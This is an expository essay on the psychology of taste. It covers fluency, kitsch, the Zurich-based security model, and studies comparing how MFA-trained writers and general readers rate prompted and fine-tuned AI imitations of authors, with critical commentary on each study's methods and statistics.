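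Both results fit the background music experiment. People enjoy ease when it stands out and they don't know its source. Someone who has read several AI stories may enjoy the next one more because the pattern has become familiar, just as the students preferred the most typical Acks. Once she recognises the pattern as a formula, she can explain the ease and may stop crediting it to the story. This extrapolates from experiments on dots and characters, but it suggests why someone who reads many AI stories might tire of them.

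### Boredom and difficulty

Ease can't be all that matters, or people would prefer a single musical note to a chord. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who revived the experimental study of art in the 1970s, proposed that liking follows an inverted U. As a work becomes more complex or novel, people like it more up to a point, then less. He argued that very simple works provide too little arousal, or stimulation, and very complex ones too much.

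Reber and colleagues try to fit the curve into their theory. People expect a very simple pattern to be easy to process and know why it is, so the ease gives them little pleasure. A moderately complex pattern that turns out to be easy is a pleasant surprise, while a very complex one is hard to process. They also note that complexity can add meaning, which may make a picture easier to understand even though it is harder to see.

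This explains why people tire of very simple things, but not why anyone would enjoy struggling with a difficult poem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics* (Graf and Landwehr, 2015) addresses this with the Pleasure-Interest Model, which divides the response to a work into two stages.

The first stage is quick and automatic. People feel pleasure if the work is easier to process than they expected, and displeasure if it is harder. Many people stop there. They go on to the second stage, deliberate engagement, if the difficulty prompts them to make an effort or if they want to learn something from the work. How much they want to learn varies by person and occasion. In this stage, their response depends on whether the work becomes easier to process as they think about it.

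| Stage | Experience of the work | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and automatic | Easier than expected | Pleasure |
| Quick and automatic | Harder than expected | Displeasure |
| Slow and deliberate | Becomes easier with effort | Interest |
| Slow and deliberate | Stays difficult despite effort | Confusion |
| Slow and deliberate | Easy throughout | Boredom |

Graf and Landwehr can then explain Berlyne's curve differently. When people only glance at works, liking should fall as complexity rises. When they engage, a moderately complex work interests them more than a simple one because it gives them more to work out, but a work that is too hard confuses them.

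They support the model with earlier experiments by other researchers. Paul Silvia showed people random polygons, from simple to complex, and asked some to choose the most pleasant and others the most interesting. People who felt able to understand complex art chose more complex polygons as the most interesting, but this confidence did not predict which polygons people chose as the most pleasant. Muth and Carbon repeatedly showed people black-and-white images, some of which contained a hidden face. Right after people spotted a face, they liked the image much more, because an image that had been difficult had just become easy to understand.

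### Two pictures of couples

A viewer can recognise the couple at a glance in both *First Kiss*, the picture of two children, and Magritte's *The Lovers*, so both have high perceptual fluency. The two pictures differ in conceptual fluency.

The children in *First Kiss* have generic faces, which makes it easier for viewers to project their own memories of first love onto them. Ortlieb and Carbon attribute the appeal of such pictures to a combination of a happy subject, easy recognition and standard associations. The happy subject matters apart from the ease of recognition. Ortlieb (2024) notes in *In the Mood for Kitsch?* that traffic signs are also easy to process, and that kitsch differs from them in its emotional content. Similarly, GPT-4o's story about the father with the toy lion may move readers both because it is about a dead child and because it is easy to follow.

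A viewer of *The Lovers* understands the embrace but not the cloth over the couple's faces. In Graf and Landwehr's model, a viewer who only glances at the picture feels displeasure. One who keeps looking may start to find explanations for the cloth, and becomes interested if they help the picture make sense, or confused if nothing does. When the same viewer studies *First Kiss* just as closely, they have nothing left to work out and will probably be bored.

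Graf and Landwehr expect that once a person has fully worked out a difficult picture, it will become easy and simply pleasant. Something like this has happened to Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*. Klimt was a leader of the Viennese avant-garde, but museum shops now sell the painting's embracing couple on mugs and pillowcases.

### Liking a work and then marking it down

The two stages may explain how one person could like a work and still judge it poor. A reader enjoys the Byron imitation the first time. She then rereads it to learn who the woman is or what broke her heart, and finds nothing more in it. She may think of the first reading when asked whether she enjoyed the poem, and of the second when asked whether it is good.

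Graf and Landwehr do not make this argument. Their model is about liking, and they count boredom as a form of dislike that can replace the original pleasure. For the argument to hold, the reader would have to remember her first response and keep it separate from her later boredom. She would also have to treat that boredom as evidence about the poem, when she might just be tired.

Reber and colleagues offer a more direct explanation of the gap between preference and quality. They suggest that people with training in art think more about the ideas behind a work and the norms of good taste, so a trained viewer may enjoy how easy a simple work is to take in and still rate it lower.

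However, ease may also make people judge a work to be better. People are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, and they could similarly mistake a poem's smoothness for merit. That would help explain why general readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher for quality as well as enjoyment. It may also explain why so few participants in the kitsch experiment enjoyed a story they called bad, since many of them read too quickly to reach the second stage.

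### Kinkade and Millais

If repetition makes people like almost anything, famous paintings might owe their reputation more to exposure than to merit. James Cutting tested this in 2003 by briefly showing psychology students Impressionist paintings, with lesser-known works appearing four times as often as famous ones. The students then preferred the lesser-known works more often than a comparison group did (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*).

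The paintings Cutting used were all arguably good, though. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with landscapes by the American painter Thomas Kinkade and the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, said in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that they chose Kinkade to represent bad art, and that one reviewer had called his work "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". After repeated exposure, people liked Kinkade's paintings less and Millais's more.

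Kieran concluded that people respond to quality as well as familiarity. On this view, more exposure gives viewers more chances to notice what is wrong with a Kinkade. But boredom could produce the same result. Other researchers have found that repetition raises liking more readily for complex images than for simple ones, so Kinkade's paintings may have fared worse because they were simple rather than bad. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test simple paintings that critics admire and complex ones that they don't. Because the study compared only two painters, any other difference between Kinkade and Millais could also explain the result.

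The result comes from a single experiment that seems not to have been directly replicated, and it measured liking rather than merit. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay considers the argument that exposure effects show there are no facts about aesthetic value, and concludes that it fails as it stands.

In tests of AI art, a rating after one look or one reading may not predict how people will feel after several. If viewers prefer *First Kiss* to *The Lovers* after five seconds, a buyer still can't tell from that which one she would rather have on her wall for a year. She could come to like either one more as it grew familiar, or get bored with it. For a birthday card, which most people look at once, a five-second rating may be enough.

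## Why does the same person want comfort at one time and challenge at another?

A person who loved a difficult film on Friday may want a romantic comedy on Monday. In the film experiments, people's choices depended on when they would watch. Ortlieb and Carbon think such choices also depend on how safe and capable people feel. In their Functional Model of Kitsch and Art (2019), people become curious about challenging art when they feel secure and want kitsch when they feel vulnerable.

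The model was published as a hypothesis. Tests so far, several of them from Ortlieb's group at the University of Bamberg, support parts of it, but they compared different people rather than following the same person through good and bad days.

### Bischof's Zurich Model

Ortlieb and Carbon based most of their account on the psychologist Norbert Bischof's Zurich Model of Social Motivation, which describes how people and other social animals decide how close to get to each other. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer illustrated the problem with porcupines that huddle together on a cold day, prick each other, move apart and get cold again.

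Bischof describes three systems, for security, arousal and autonomy, that work rather like thermostats. Each has a set point, which is the level a person wants at the time. If the current level is above or below the set point, the person tries to correct it.

| System | Set point | Response to too little | Response to too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (warmth and protection from familiar people) | Dependency | Seeks out familiar people | Avoids them, as teenagers often avoid their parents |
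| Arousal (stimulation from anything unfamiliar) | Enterprise | Explores and looks for someone or something new | Feels distress and withdraws |
| Autonomy (independence and self-determination) | Autonomy claim | Becomes assertive, demanding or even aggressive | Behaves humbly or submissively |

Suppose a woman walking home at night sees a tall stranger coming towards her. Her arousal goes up, and if it rises above her enterprise, she crosses the street. On a night when her enterprise is higher, the same stranger at the same distance may only make her curious, and she says hello.

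A rise in the autonomy claim also changes the other set points, lowering dependency and raising enterprise. A child who has just learned to cycle to school alone wants less looking after and more adventure. Bischof expects dependency to be high in infancy and the autonomy claim to peak in puberty. His evolutionary explanation is that teenagers who lose interest in familiar people and become curious about strangers are unlikely to choose a close relative as a partner.

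Sometimes people can't change their distance from others. A student in an exam, for example, can't leave the room or call her mother. Bischof therefore adds a coping system, which includes aggression, asking for help, and invention. Invention includes the use of symbols, so the student may put a stuffed animal on her desk. Ortlieb and Carbon expect pictures and ornaments to matter most in situations like this.

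### From confidence to taste

Ortlieb and Carbon argue that kitsch resembles a trusted carer because it is familiar, unambiguous and emotionally warm. A newborn can't check who its parents are, so it does well to treat the people it sees most often as safe. They think this rule of thumb extends to places and objects, which would explain why people are attached to heirlooms and souvenirs. Challenging art is more like a stranger, since it is unfamiliar and hard to interpret.

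Their explanation begins with self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can complete tasks and solve problems. The steps are:

1. Success, or a safe and familiar setting, raises self-efficacy.
2. Higher self-efficacy raises the autonomy claim.
3. The higher autonomy claim lowers dependency and raises enterprise, so the person needs less security and wants more novelty.
4. The person thinks less about preventing harm and more about learning or achieving something. Psychologists call these two outlooks a prevention focus and a promotion focus.
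5. The person's liking shifts away from kitsch and towards novel, complex or ambiguous art.

A threat to a person's self-efficacy lowers their autonomy claim, which increases their need for security, so they come to prefer familiar and comforting work.

A person's usual preference is separate from the size and direction of the shift. Ortlieb and Carbon assume that training in art moves the usual preference towards difficult work. Monet's water lilies are too conventional for some viewers and too abstract for others. A curator having a bad week might therefore turn from more difficult work to Monet, while someone with no training might find even Monet too demanding in a bad week and prefer a picture of puppies.

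### One viewer, one print and two days

Imagine that a print of *First Kiss*, the picture of two round-cheeked children, hangs in the corridor outside Ana's office. One morning she finishes a hard project and her colleagues praise it. Her self-efficacy and autonomy claim are both high, so she needs little reassurance and would like to see something new. She recognises the children at once, finds nothing else in the picture and calls it kitsch. Ortlieb and Carbon would expect her to feel bored or even a little dejected, because she was hoping to gain something and didn't.

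A month later, Ana is waiting to hear whether she will lose her job. She feels less able to cope, so her autonomy claim falls and her dependency rises. Her friends are all at work. This time the children's familiar faces and obvious affection comfort her, and she likes the print more and is less inclined to call it kitsch. Magritte's *The Lovers* would probably make her more uneasy, because the covered faces would raise her arousal when it is already too high.

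Ana's enjoyment matches her judgment on both days. The print bores her when she thinks it is kitsch, and she likes it when she is less sure that it is. The model therefore describes a change of mind, not a gap between her enjoyment and her judgment. Her mood could create a gap on the anxious day if it affected her enjoyment more than her opinion, but Ortlieb and Carbon expect both to change.

### Thinking about death

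Psychologists who want to make people feel insecure often ask them to think about their own death. Ortlieb's dissertation reports two experiments that used this method. In the first, held online, 50 students thought about either their own death or dental pain. After a short distraction, they rated 21 decorative objects from 1 to 6 for kitschiness and for how much they liked them. Another 50 students rated the objects without thinking about either subject first.

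The students who had thought about death gave an average kitsch rating of 4.0, compared with 4.5 from the students who had gone straight to the objects. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the objects.

The second experiment tested 95 students in a laboratory. Some thought about death, either alone or in groups of three, and others thought about being in a severe car accident. Both death groups gave an average kitsch rating of 3.9. Liking again stayed about the same.

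The lower kitsch ratings fit the model better than they fit its main rival, terror management theory. According to that theory, people cope with the fear of death by holding more firmly to their culture's beliefs. Ortlieb reasoned that because "kitsch" is a term of abuse in German culture, thoughts of death should make people apply it more harshly, but they applied it less harshly.

But the model also predicts that liking should rise, and that dental pain and car accidents should have some effect, since they too threaten a person's sense of safety. Neither prediction held. Ortlieb suggests that people can take precautions against accidents but not against death, and that they may first judge a work less harshly and only later like it more. He offered both explanations after seeing the results, so they need separate tests.

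Another problem with the comparison is that Ortlieb used the same 50 untreated students in both experiments. If those students rated decorative objects unusually harshly, both experiments would show a difference even if thinking about death had no effect. Their average rating of 4.5 was also fairly close to the top of the scale, which left less room for ratings to rise than to fall.

The method is also in doubt. A 2019 multi-laboratory study by Klein and colleagues failed to replicate a classic finding about reminders of death, and Ortlieb cites this as a reason to try other methods. The same doubt applies to a result that Ortlieb and Carbon use to support the model. Landau and colleagues (2006) found that people with a strong need for structure liked modern art less after thinking about death.

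The model was meant to explain why people *enjoy* comforting work more when they feel insecure. Even if the Bamberg results are sound, they are odd support for it, because the students' kitsch ratings became milder while their enjoyment stayed the same.

### Encouragement, sadness and exclusion

Other researchers have changed people's confidence or mood without mentioning death. In *Affect and self-efficacy infuse the experience of ambivalent photographs*, Muth, Albrecht and Carbon (2017) used photographs that a viewer could see as sad or happy, or as dangerous or sweet. Participants first did a puzzle, and those who received encouraging feedback on it then rated the photographs as more positive.

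Ortlieb and Carbon cite this as evidence that confidence makes people more open to ambiguity, and it directly tests the first step in their chain. However, the participants rated how positive the photographs were, which may differ from how much they liked them. Someone who has just heard that she did well may settle the ambiguity by noticing the happy interpretation, and then her rating is weak evidence of whether she enjoys ambiguity. Muth and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to mood as well as self-efficacy.

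Two older experiments provide better evidence that a person's state changes what they like. De Vries and colleagues (2010) asked people to describe a happy or a sad memory, then showed them typical and untypical visual patterns. Sad participants preferred the typical patterns, while happy participants recognised these as more familiar but did not like them more.

Freitas and colleagues (2005) asked one group to describe ways of achieving good health, good grades and financial success, and another to describe ways of avoiding illness and failure. Everyone then rated pictures of ordinary objects, some of which were easier to recognise because a matching outline was shown first. Only the group that had described ways of avoiding illness and failure preferred the easier pictures.

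These results suggest that ease is more attractive to people who are sad or trying to avoid trouble. They add to the fluency research, in which ease was usually pleasant whatever the viewer's aims. But the patterns and objects were emotionally neutral, and Ortlieb and Carbon consider a warm subject the most important ingredient of kitsch.

In a study of shopping preferences, Loveland and colleagues (2010) used a computer game in which the other players either throw a ball to the participant or leave them out. Ortlieb reports that participants whose need to belong had become stronger preferred nostalgic products. He recommends this game for future tests because researchers can use it to make people feel included as well as excluded. However, nostalgic products don't have to be kitsch. A well-designed 1960s radio could remind someone of their childhood without being sentimental.

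### People who need more security

If insecurity makes kitsch more appealing, people with a strong need for security should generally like it more than others do. Ortlieb reports a study in which 96 people, mostly psychology students, completed a questionnaire based on the Zurich Model, with statements such as "I need familiar people around me". They then rated photographs of 200 decorative objects and eight plain household ones.

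The researchers divided the participants into thirds according to their need for security. As predicted, people with a greater need liked the objects more and found them less kitschy. But when the researchers looked at men and women separately, the pattern appeared only among the women, and just nine women were in the lowest third. People who wanted more arousal showed the opposite pattern, but it was weaker and did not follow a straight line.

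Ninety-five of the same participants also answered questions about how they deal with anxiety. The 27 "sensitizers", who are alert to threats and find uncertainty hard to bear, liked the objects more and found them less kitschy than the 35 "repressors", who tend to avoid or deny threats. This also fits the model, but here the difference was larger among the men. Ortlieb and Carbon expect men and women to differ in their average needs, but that does not explain why the link between need and taste would be missing in men in one analysis and stronger in them in the other.

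The researchers thought that people who were both alert to threats and inclined to avoid them would respond like sensitizers, but they responded like repressors. Ortlieb suggests that people who avoid threatening thoughts may also be reluctant to admit to feelings, including the affection that kitsch inspires. If so, the groups differ partly in what they will admit to liking.

The statistics also make these results look firmer than they are. The analyses treated the 208 photographs as separate cases, so they show that the pattern held across many objects, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold for a different group of people.

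In another study, on the arousing end of the scale, seventy people rated 30 realistic charcoal drawings by the American artist Robert Longo. Half showed threatening subjects such as sharks and guns, and half showed subjects such as roses and children's faces. People who described themselves as resilient and self-confident tended to like the threatening drawings more, while those who described themselves as vulnerable and dependent tended to like them less. The model predicts this, although confident people may differ from others in many ways besides their need for security.

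The comparison of 36 volunteers from Bavaria, Serbia and Slovenia offers little support for the model. Ortlieb and colleagues had expected people with conservative or hedonistic values to like kitsch more, but the value that predicted liking was self-transcendence, which includes concern for other people's welfare. Ortlieb and Carbon treat this as support because kitsch is supposed to satisfy a need for closeness, but caring about others is different from needing their protection. The volunteers also liked exciting objects, which fits poorly with the idea that kitsch appeals to people who want less arousal. Ortlieb has since suggested that kitsch might cheer people up as well as calm them down.

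### Teenagers and garden gnomes

The model's predictions about age have had mixed success. Since the autonomy claim peaks in puberty, teenagers should want especially arousing entertainment. Ortlieb cites market research in which the preference for horror films was highest among 15- to 19-year-olds, particularly boys, and a large study in which the taste for aggressive and tense music was strongest in early adolescence. Younger children have higher dependency, so they should especially like familiar things. However, Bornstein's (1989) review of many experiments found that repeated exposure increased liking less in children than in adults.

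The Covid-19 pandemic was a test on a much larger scale, because it frightened people and kept them apart. If the model is right, demand for kitsch should have risen. Demand for garden gnomes did rise, but sales of cuckoo clocks fell by more than half. We can't learn much about taste from either change, because people had more time for their gardens during the lockdowns, and cuckoo clocks are a souvenir that tourists buy in the Black Forest.

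### Results that would count against the model

The model is hard to refute partly because each person has their own starting point. An anxious person who chooses an abstract painting may usually prefer something even more difficult, so researchers also need to know what she chooses at other times.

Ortlieb proposes a diary study in which people use an app for weeks or months to record their worries and the art they choose. If the diaries showed that anxious people like kitsch more than confident people do, but that nobody's taste changes between their own good and bad days, then the differences found in the studies of motives and coping styles would be stable differences in personality, and the model's central claim would be wrong.

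Experiments could also count against the model. If it is right, excluding people from a game should make kitsch more attractive to them, and giving them a sense of achievement should make it less attractive. If only one of these had the expected effect, the model would need revision. If both did, but the effects disappeared once researchers controlled for mood, the steps involving self-efficacy and autonomy would be unnecessary, because a simpler explanation would be that sad people like familiar things.

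Birth order offers another way to test Ortlieb's model. Frank Sulloway argues that firstborns tend to be more self-confident than their younger siblings but less open to new ideas. Ortlieb points out that, by Sulloway's theory, firstborns should be the ones who love kitsch, whereas his own model implies that their confidence will draw them to challenging art.

Ortlieb also acknowledges gaps in the model itself. The model describes what people want when they start looking at a work, but it has no feedback loop to represent how looking then affects them. If *First Kiss* comforts Ana, a few minutes with it should make her feel more secure and reduce her wish for more of the same. The model also treats power, prestige and achievement as a single source of confidence, although a domineering manager and an admired pianist might well have different tastes.

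### No tests with AI-made works

Nobody appears to have tested the model with AI-made stories or pictures. Klinge and colleagues use it to help explain why kitsch is popular, but their experiment did not try to change how secure readers felt. Most of their readers preferred GPT-4o's stories, presumably under ordinary conditions. Ortlieb and Carbon could say that general readers usually prefer easier work anyway. That may be true, but it explains the preference by people's starting points, not by a change in how secure they feel.

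A direct test would bring the same readers in for two sessions. They would play the ball game before each session, and be left out one time and included the other. In each session, they would read a new pair of stories, one by an AI and one by a person, and say which they enjoyed more and which they thought was better. The researchers would vary the order of the sessions and check beforehand that the pairs were equally matched.

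The choice of stories would matter too. Ortlieb and Carbon exclude death and loss from kitsch, so they might not expect GPT-4o's story about the father with the toy lion to comfort an anxious reader. A story about a family reunion would be a fairer test. If readers enjoyed it more after being left out but did not think it was any better, their need for comfort would have created a gap between each reader's enjoyment of the story and their judgment of its quality.

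## Why do trained and general readers disagree about AI writing?

People with professional training in writing often reject AI prose that other educated readers prefer. They object to stock phrases, overdone comparisons and needless explanation, while general readers give more credit for clarity and flow. But when researchers trained a model on an author's books instead of only giving it instructions, both groups preferred its imitations of that author to those by human writers.

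The best evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which both groups judged the same pairs of texts. The trained readers were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Together, the two groups made 10,920 blind judgements.

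### Fifty authors and two kinds of imitation

The 28 trained readers also wrote the human texts. Three of them imitated each of 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney, which gave 150 excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received a description of what happens in a real passage by the author, notes on the author's style and 20 sample excerpts.

The AI excerpts came from two methods. In the first, the prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and samples as the human writers.

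The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the model would later have to imitate out of the training data.

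In half the judgements, readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt and chose the better-written one. In the other half, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and nobody judged their own writing.

The study compares two groups' quality judgements, based on a fairly narrow idea of quality. The instructions on quality mentioned coherence, fluency and effectiveness, but not originality or insight. Neither question was about enjoyment.

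### From odds ratios to percentages

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt as better written 57.8% of the time, so its odds were 57.8 ÷ 42.2, or 1.37. The odds for the human excerpt were 42.2 ÷ 57.8, or 0.73. Dividing 1.37 by 0.73 gives the odds ratio, about 1.87. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers favoured the human excerpts.

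| Question and method | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios exaggerate the preferences. Every choice of an AI excerpt is also a rejection of a human one, so dividing one set of odds by the other counts the same preference twice. The paper describes the trained readers' preference for human writing over the prompted models' output as six- to eightfold, but they chose the human excerpt as better written in 73% of judgements, less than three times as often as they chose the AI excerpt.

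Still, the two groups disagreed about the prompted models. General readers chose the AI excerpts for quality 30 percentage points more often than trained readers did. Fine-tuning reduced that difference to 12 points.

### How much readers agreed with each other

Trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

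κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Trained readers agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, these values mean that two trained readers agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%. After fine-tuning, kappa for quality was 0.67 among trained readers and 0.12 among general readers.

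General readers gave the fine-tuned model 70% of their votes, while random choices would have given it about half. A group can have a clear overall preference and a kappa near zero. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI excerpt, whichever pair they saw, the AI would win easily, but kappa would be 0, because it measures whether readers agree about which pairs are the exceptions.

Low agreement means that one general reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, but the average of many readers' choices is more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of averaged ratings, the average of 19 readers with a kappa of 0.08 is almost as reliable as the average of three readers with a kappa of 0.41.

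The figure does not show why general readers disagreed. They may have had different but settled tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest, or they may have judged less carefully. The researchers made carelessness less likely by excluding people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. But to tell settled tastes from inconsistent judgments, they would have had to show the same readers the same pairs twice.

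The trained readers may have agreed so often because they noticed features that other people missed, because they had learned the same preferences, or for both reasons. They came from a small number of American writing programmes, and one of them later said that students arrive having read "the same canon". Whether their training gives their verdicts more authority is a separate question.

### The reasons readers gave

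Everyone had to explain their choices in a few sentences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed these explanations from the same 28 trained readers and a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. They also called excerpts moving or beautiful, usually without saying why. Trained readers wrote more, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and more often discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

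Two trained readers compared imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux in which a working-class girl eats in an expensive restaurant. Both preferred the version in which the narrator, watching another girl eat yogurt, says she didn't know what yogurt was. They marked down the other version because it explained the class difference outright. Deena Weisberg noticed that ChatGPT's stories also tended to explain things outright.

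General readers could object to difficult prose even when the task was to imitate a difficult style. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

The clearest example is a scene based on the work of Tony Tulathimutte, an American novelist. A man named Kant emails his friends and family to tell them he is gay. He fears the worst, but a few of them reply with heart emojis. The prompted GPT-4o's version compares the possible subject lines to tarot cards predicting his fate and says the following weeks stretch out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. One asked why anything would "unspool" in technicolor, and another complained that the ending explained what the reader had just seen.

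The fine-tuned model's version is crude, funny and full of internet slang. This time all three trained readers preferred the AI version, and two of them praised its narrative voice. But a general reader who compared the same excerpts found the AI version "hard to grasp at first", had to reread it, and preferred the human version because its language was simple and clear.

In that comparison, trained readers chose the AI writing and a general reader chose the human writing, the reverse of the usual pattern. The general reader's choice fits the research on processing fluency. The groups differed over how much work a reader should have to do, and prompted models happened to write prose that takes little work to read.

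In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) also found two kinds of reader. They combined five earlier datasets covering a total of 101 readers and 1,471 short texts. For each text, they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in mood. They built a statistical model of each reader's choices and grouped readers whose choices seemed to depend on the same features.

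One group was mostly general readers, whose choices depended more on vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. They liked elaborate sentences as long as the text stayed easy to read. The other group was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and the handling of emotion. They tended to prefer texts that were less cheerful overall and had more changes of mood.

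However, the two groups in this analysis had mostly read different texts. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary people with those of a small language model, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. Critics and writers compared *New Yorker* stories with stories by older chatbots, and preferred the AI's 2% of the time. Much of that difference must come from the quality of the human writing. The apparent difference in priorities may also partly reflect the texts, since readers can't reward variety of theme if every text has about the same amount. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs of texts.

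### How much clichés explain

To find out what put trained readers off, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted clichés, which they defined as ready-made phrases that have lost their force through overuse. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and a phrase counted only if two of the researchers independently accepted it. They then calculated cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belonged to these phrases.

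The researchers also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In comparisons between prompted and human excerpts, trained readers were much less likely to choose a text with a high Pangram score, while general readers did not penalise such texts.

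Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. Adding two other stylistic features raised this to 25.4%. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for only 1.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The data support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that the reversal occurs because fine-tuning removes quirks such as clichés. Clichés explain about a sixth of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' preferences, and all three features together leave three quarters of it unexplained. Pangram also gave nearly every prompted excerpt a score close to 1 and nearly every human excerpt a score close to 0. Its score was therefore almost equivalent to the author's identity, so the link mostly restates that trained readers preferred the human excerpts. No one removed the clichés from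 an excerpt and asked readers to judge it again, which would be a more direct test.

A cliché may well have opposite effects on general and trained readers. General readers understand a familiar phrase at once, which makes the prose easier to read. A trained reader who has crossed out the same phrase in dozens of student stories is more likely to notice that it is unoriginal.

Exposure to AI writing could matter as much as literary training. Most people identify AI text with about the accuracy of random guessing, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified it accurately. The trained readers in the MFA study had all taught undergraduates, and several said in interviews that they could usually recognise AI prose. They may have tired of its patterns, or guessed which excerpt was the AI's, even though authorship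 was hidden, and marked it down for that reason. Testing engineers who use chatbots all day but have never studied fiction would help to separate the effects of exposure and training.

### Writers who found out they had chosen the AI

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers agreed to an hour-long interview. Chakrabarty and Dhillon first sent each writer 15 pairs in which the AI had won. In ten, another trained reader had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had chosen an AI excerpt over a colleague's.

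Many of the writers were upset. One felt "pretty horrified", and another called the result deeply distressing. A third writer was more disappointed that she had chosen the AI than that she had lost to it, because "you want to always be picking the person". Another, who had imitated Roxane Gay, an author she admired, began to doubt her own command of language.

Several trained readers reconsidered what they had been judging. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen easier writing over something more unusual. This suggests that trained readers may also fall back on ease when comparing short excerpts one after another. Others looked for the value of writing outside the finished text. One considered writing a way of seeing or thinking, which a person loses by handing the work to a machine.

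These interviews are weak evidence about the excerpts, because by then the writers knew who had written each one and had seen only the comparisons that the AI won. The interviews do show that some writers were less sure of their standards than their fairly high agreement suggests.

### A gap that depends on the method

How much trained and general readers disagreed about AI writing depended on the model and how the researchers used it. GPT-4o's prompted excerpts divided readers most. General readers chose them as better written 62% of the time and trained readers only 19%, a gap of 43 points. With the same instructions, the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 60% and 43%, a gap of 17 points.

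After fine-tuning, general readers' preference for GPT-4o's excerpts rose from 62% to 70%, while trained readers' rose from 19% to 58%. The gap shrank because trained readers now favored the AI excerpts too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had found no significant gap after fine-tuning with a smaller group of general readers, but one remained in the larger sample.

In a related point about novels, *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, what they ask for and how they organise the work. Many experiments use a standard chat window and a generic request. GPT-4o's story about the father with the toy lion came from simple instructions of this kind.

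The before-and-after comparison has some limitations. The prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, with one AI excerpt per author. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips in the fine-tuned excerpts, and generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the required content. But the human excerpts for those 30 authors were the same in both conditions, so weaker human writing cannot explain the reversal.

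Trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts was also modest, at 58% (95% confidence interval 52% to 64%). Across both groups, results varied by author, from about 49% for imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to over 90% for Cheryl Strayed. The amount of training text made no detectable difference.

### Imitation and originality

The strongest reason for caution is that the task was imitation, so the writers and the models did not have to invent a subject, a plot or a voice. Tulathimutte came up with both Kant's fear of a catastrophe that never comes and the style in which the fine-tuned model described it. A reader can rightly judge the result well written without crediting the model with originality or insight.

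The fine-tuned models had also trained on the author's books, apart from the target passage, while the human writers received 20 excerpts. The researchers checked for copying and replaced outputs that reproduced the original passage. In the outputs they used, zero to about 10% of the words were in phrases that also appear in the author's books, and some of those words were in the instructions too. Copying remains a concern for the method in general, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models recall copyrighted books word for word.

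Imitating a famous author may not show human writers at their best either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics and that $75 may not motivate anyone to do their best work. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that even with the content fixed, a writer still has to choose every word and sentence. That is a fair defence of the task as a test of prose style, but a test of originality would need new stories from writers and models in their own voices.

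### Longer works and newer models

Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that their results for short excerpts do not extend to long works. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a company's book-writing model, which scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all seven of the company's tests of opening chapters. Those tests measure features that narrative theory associates with good fiction, so they do not show whether trained readers would prefer the model's chapters, let alone its full books.

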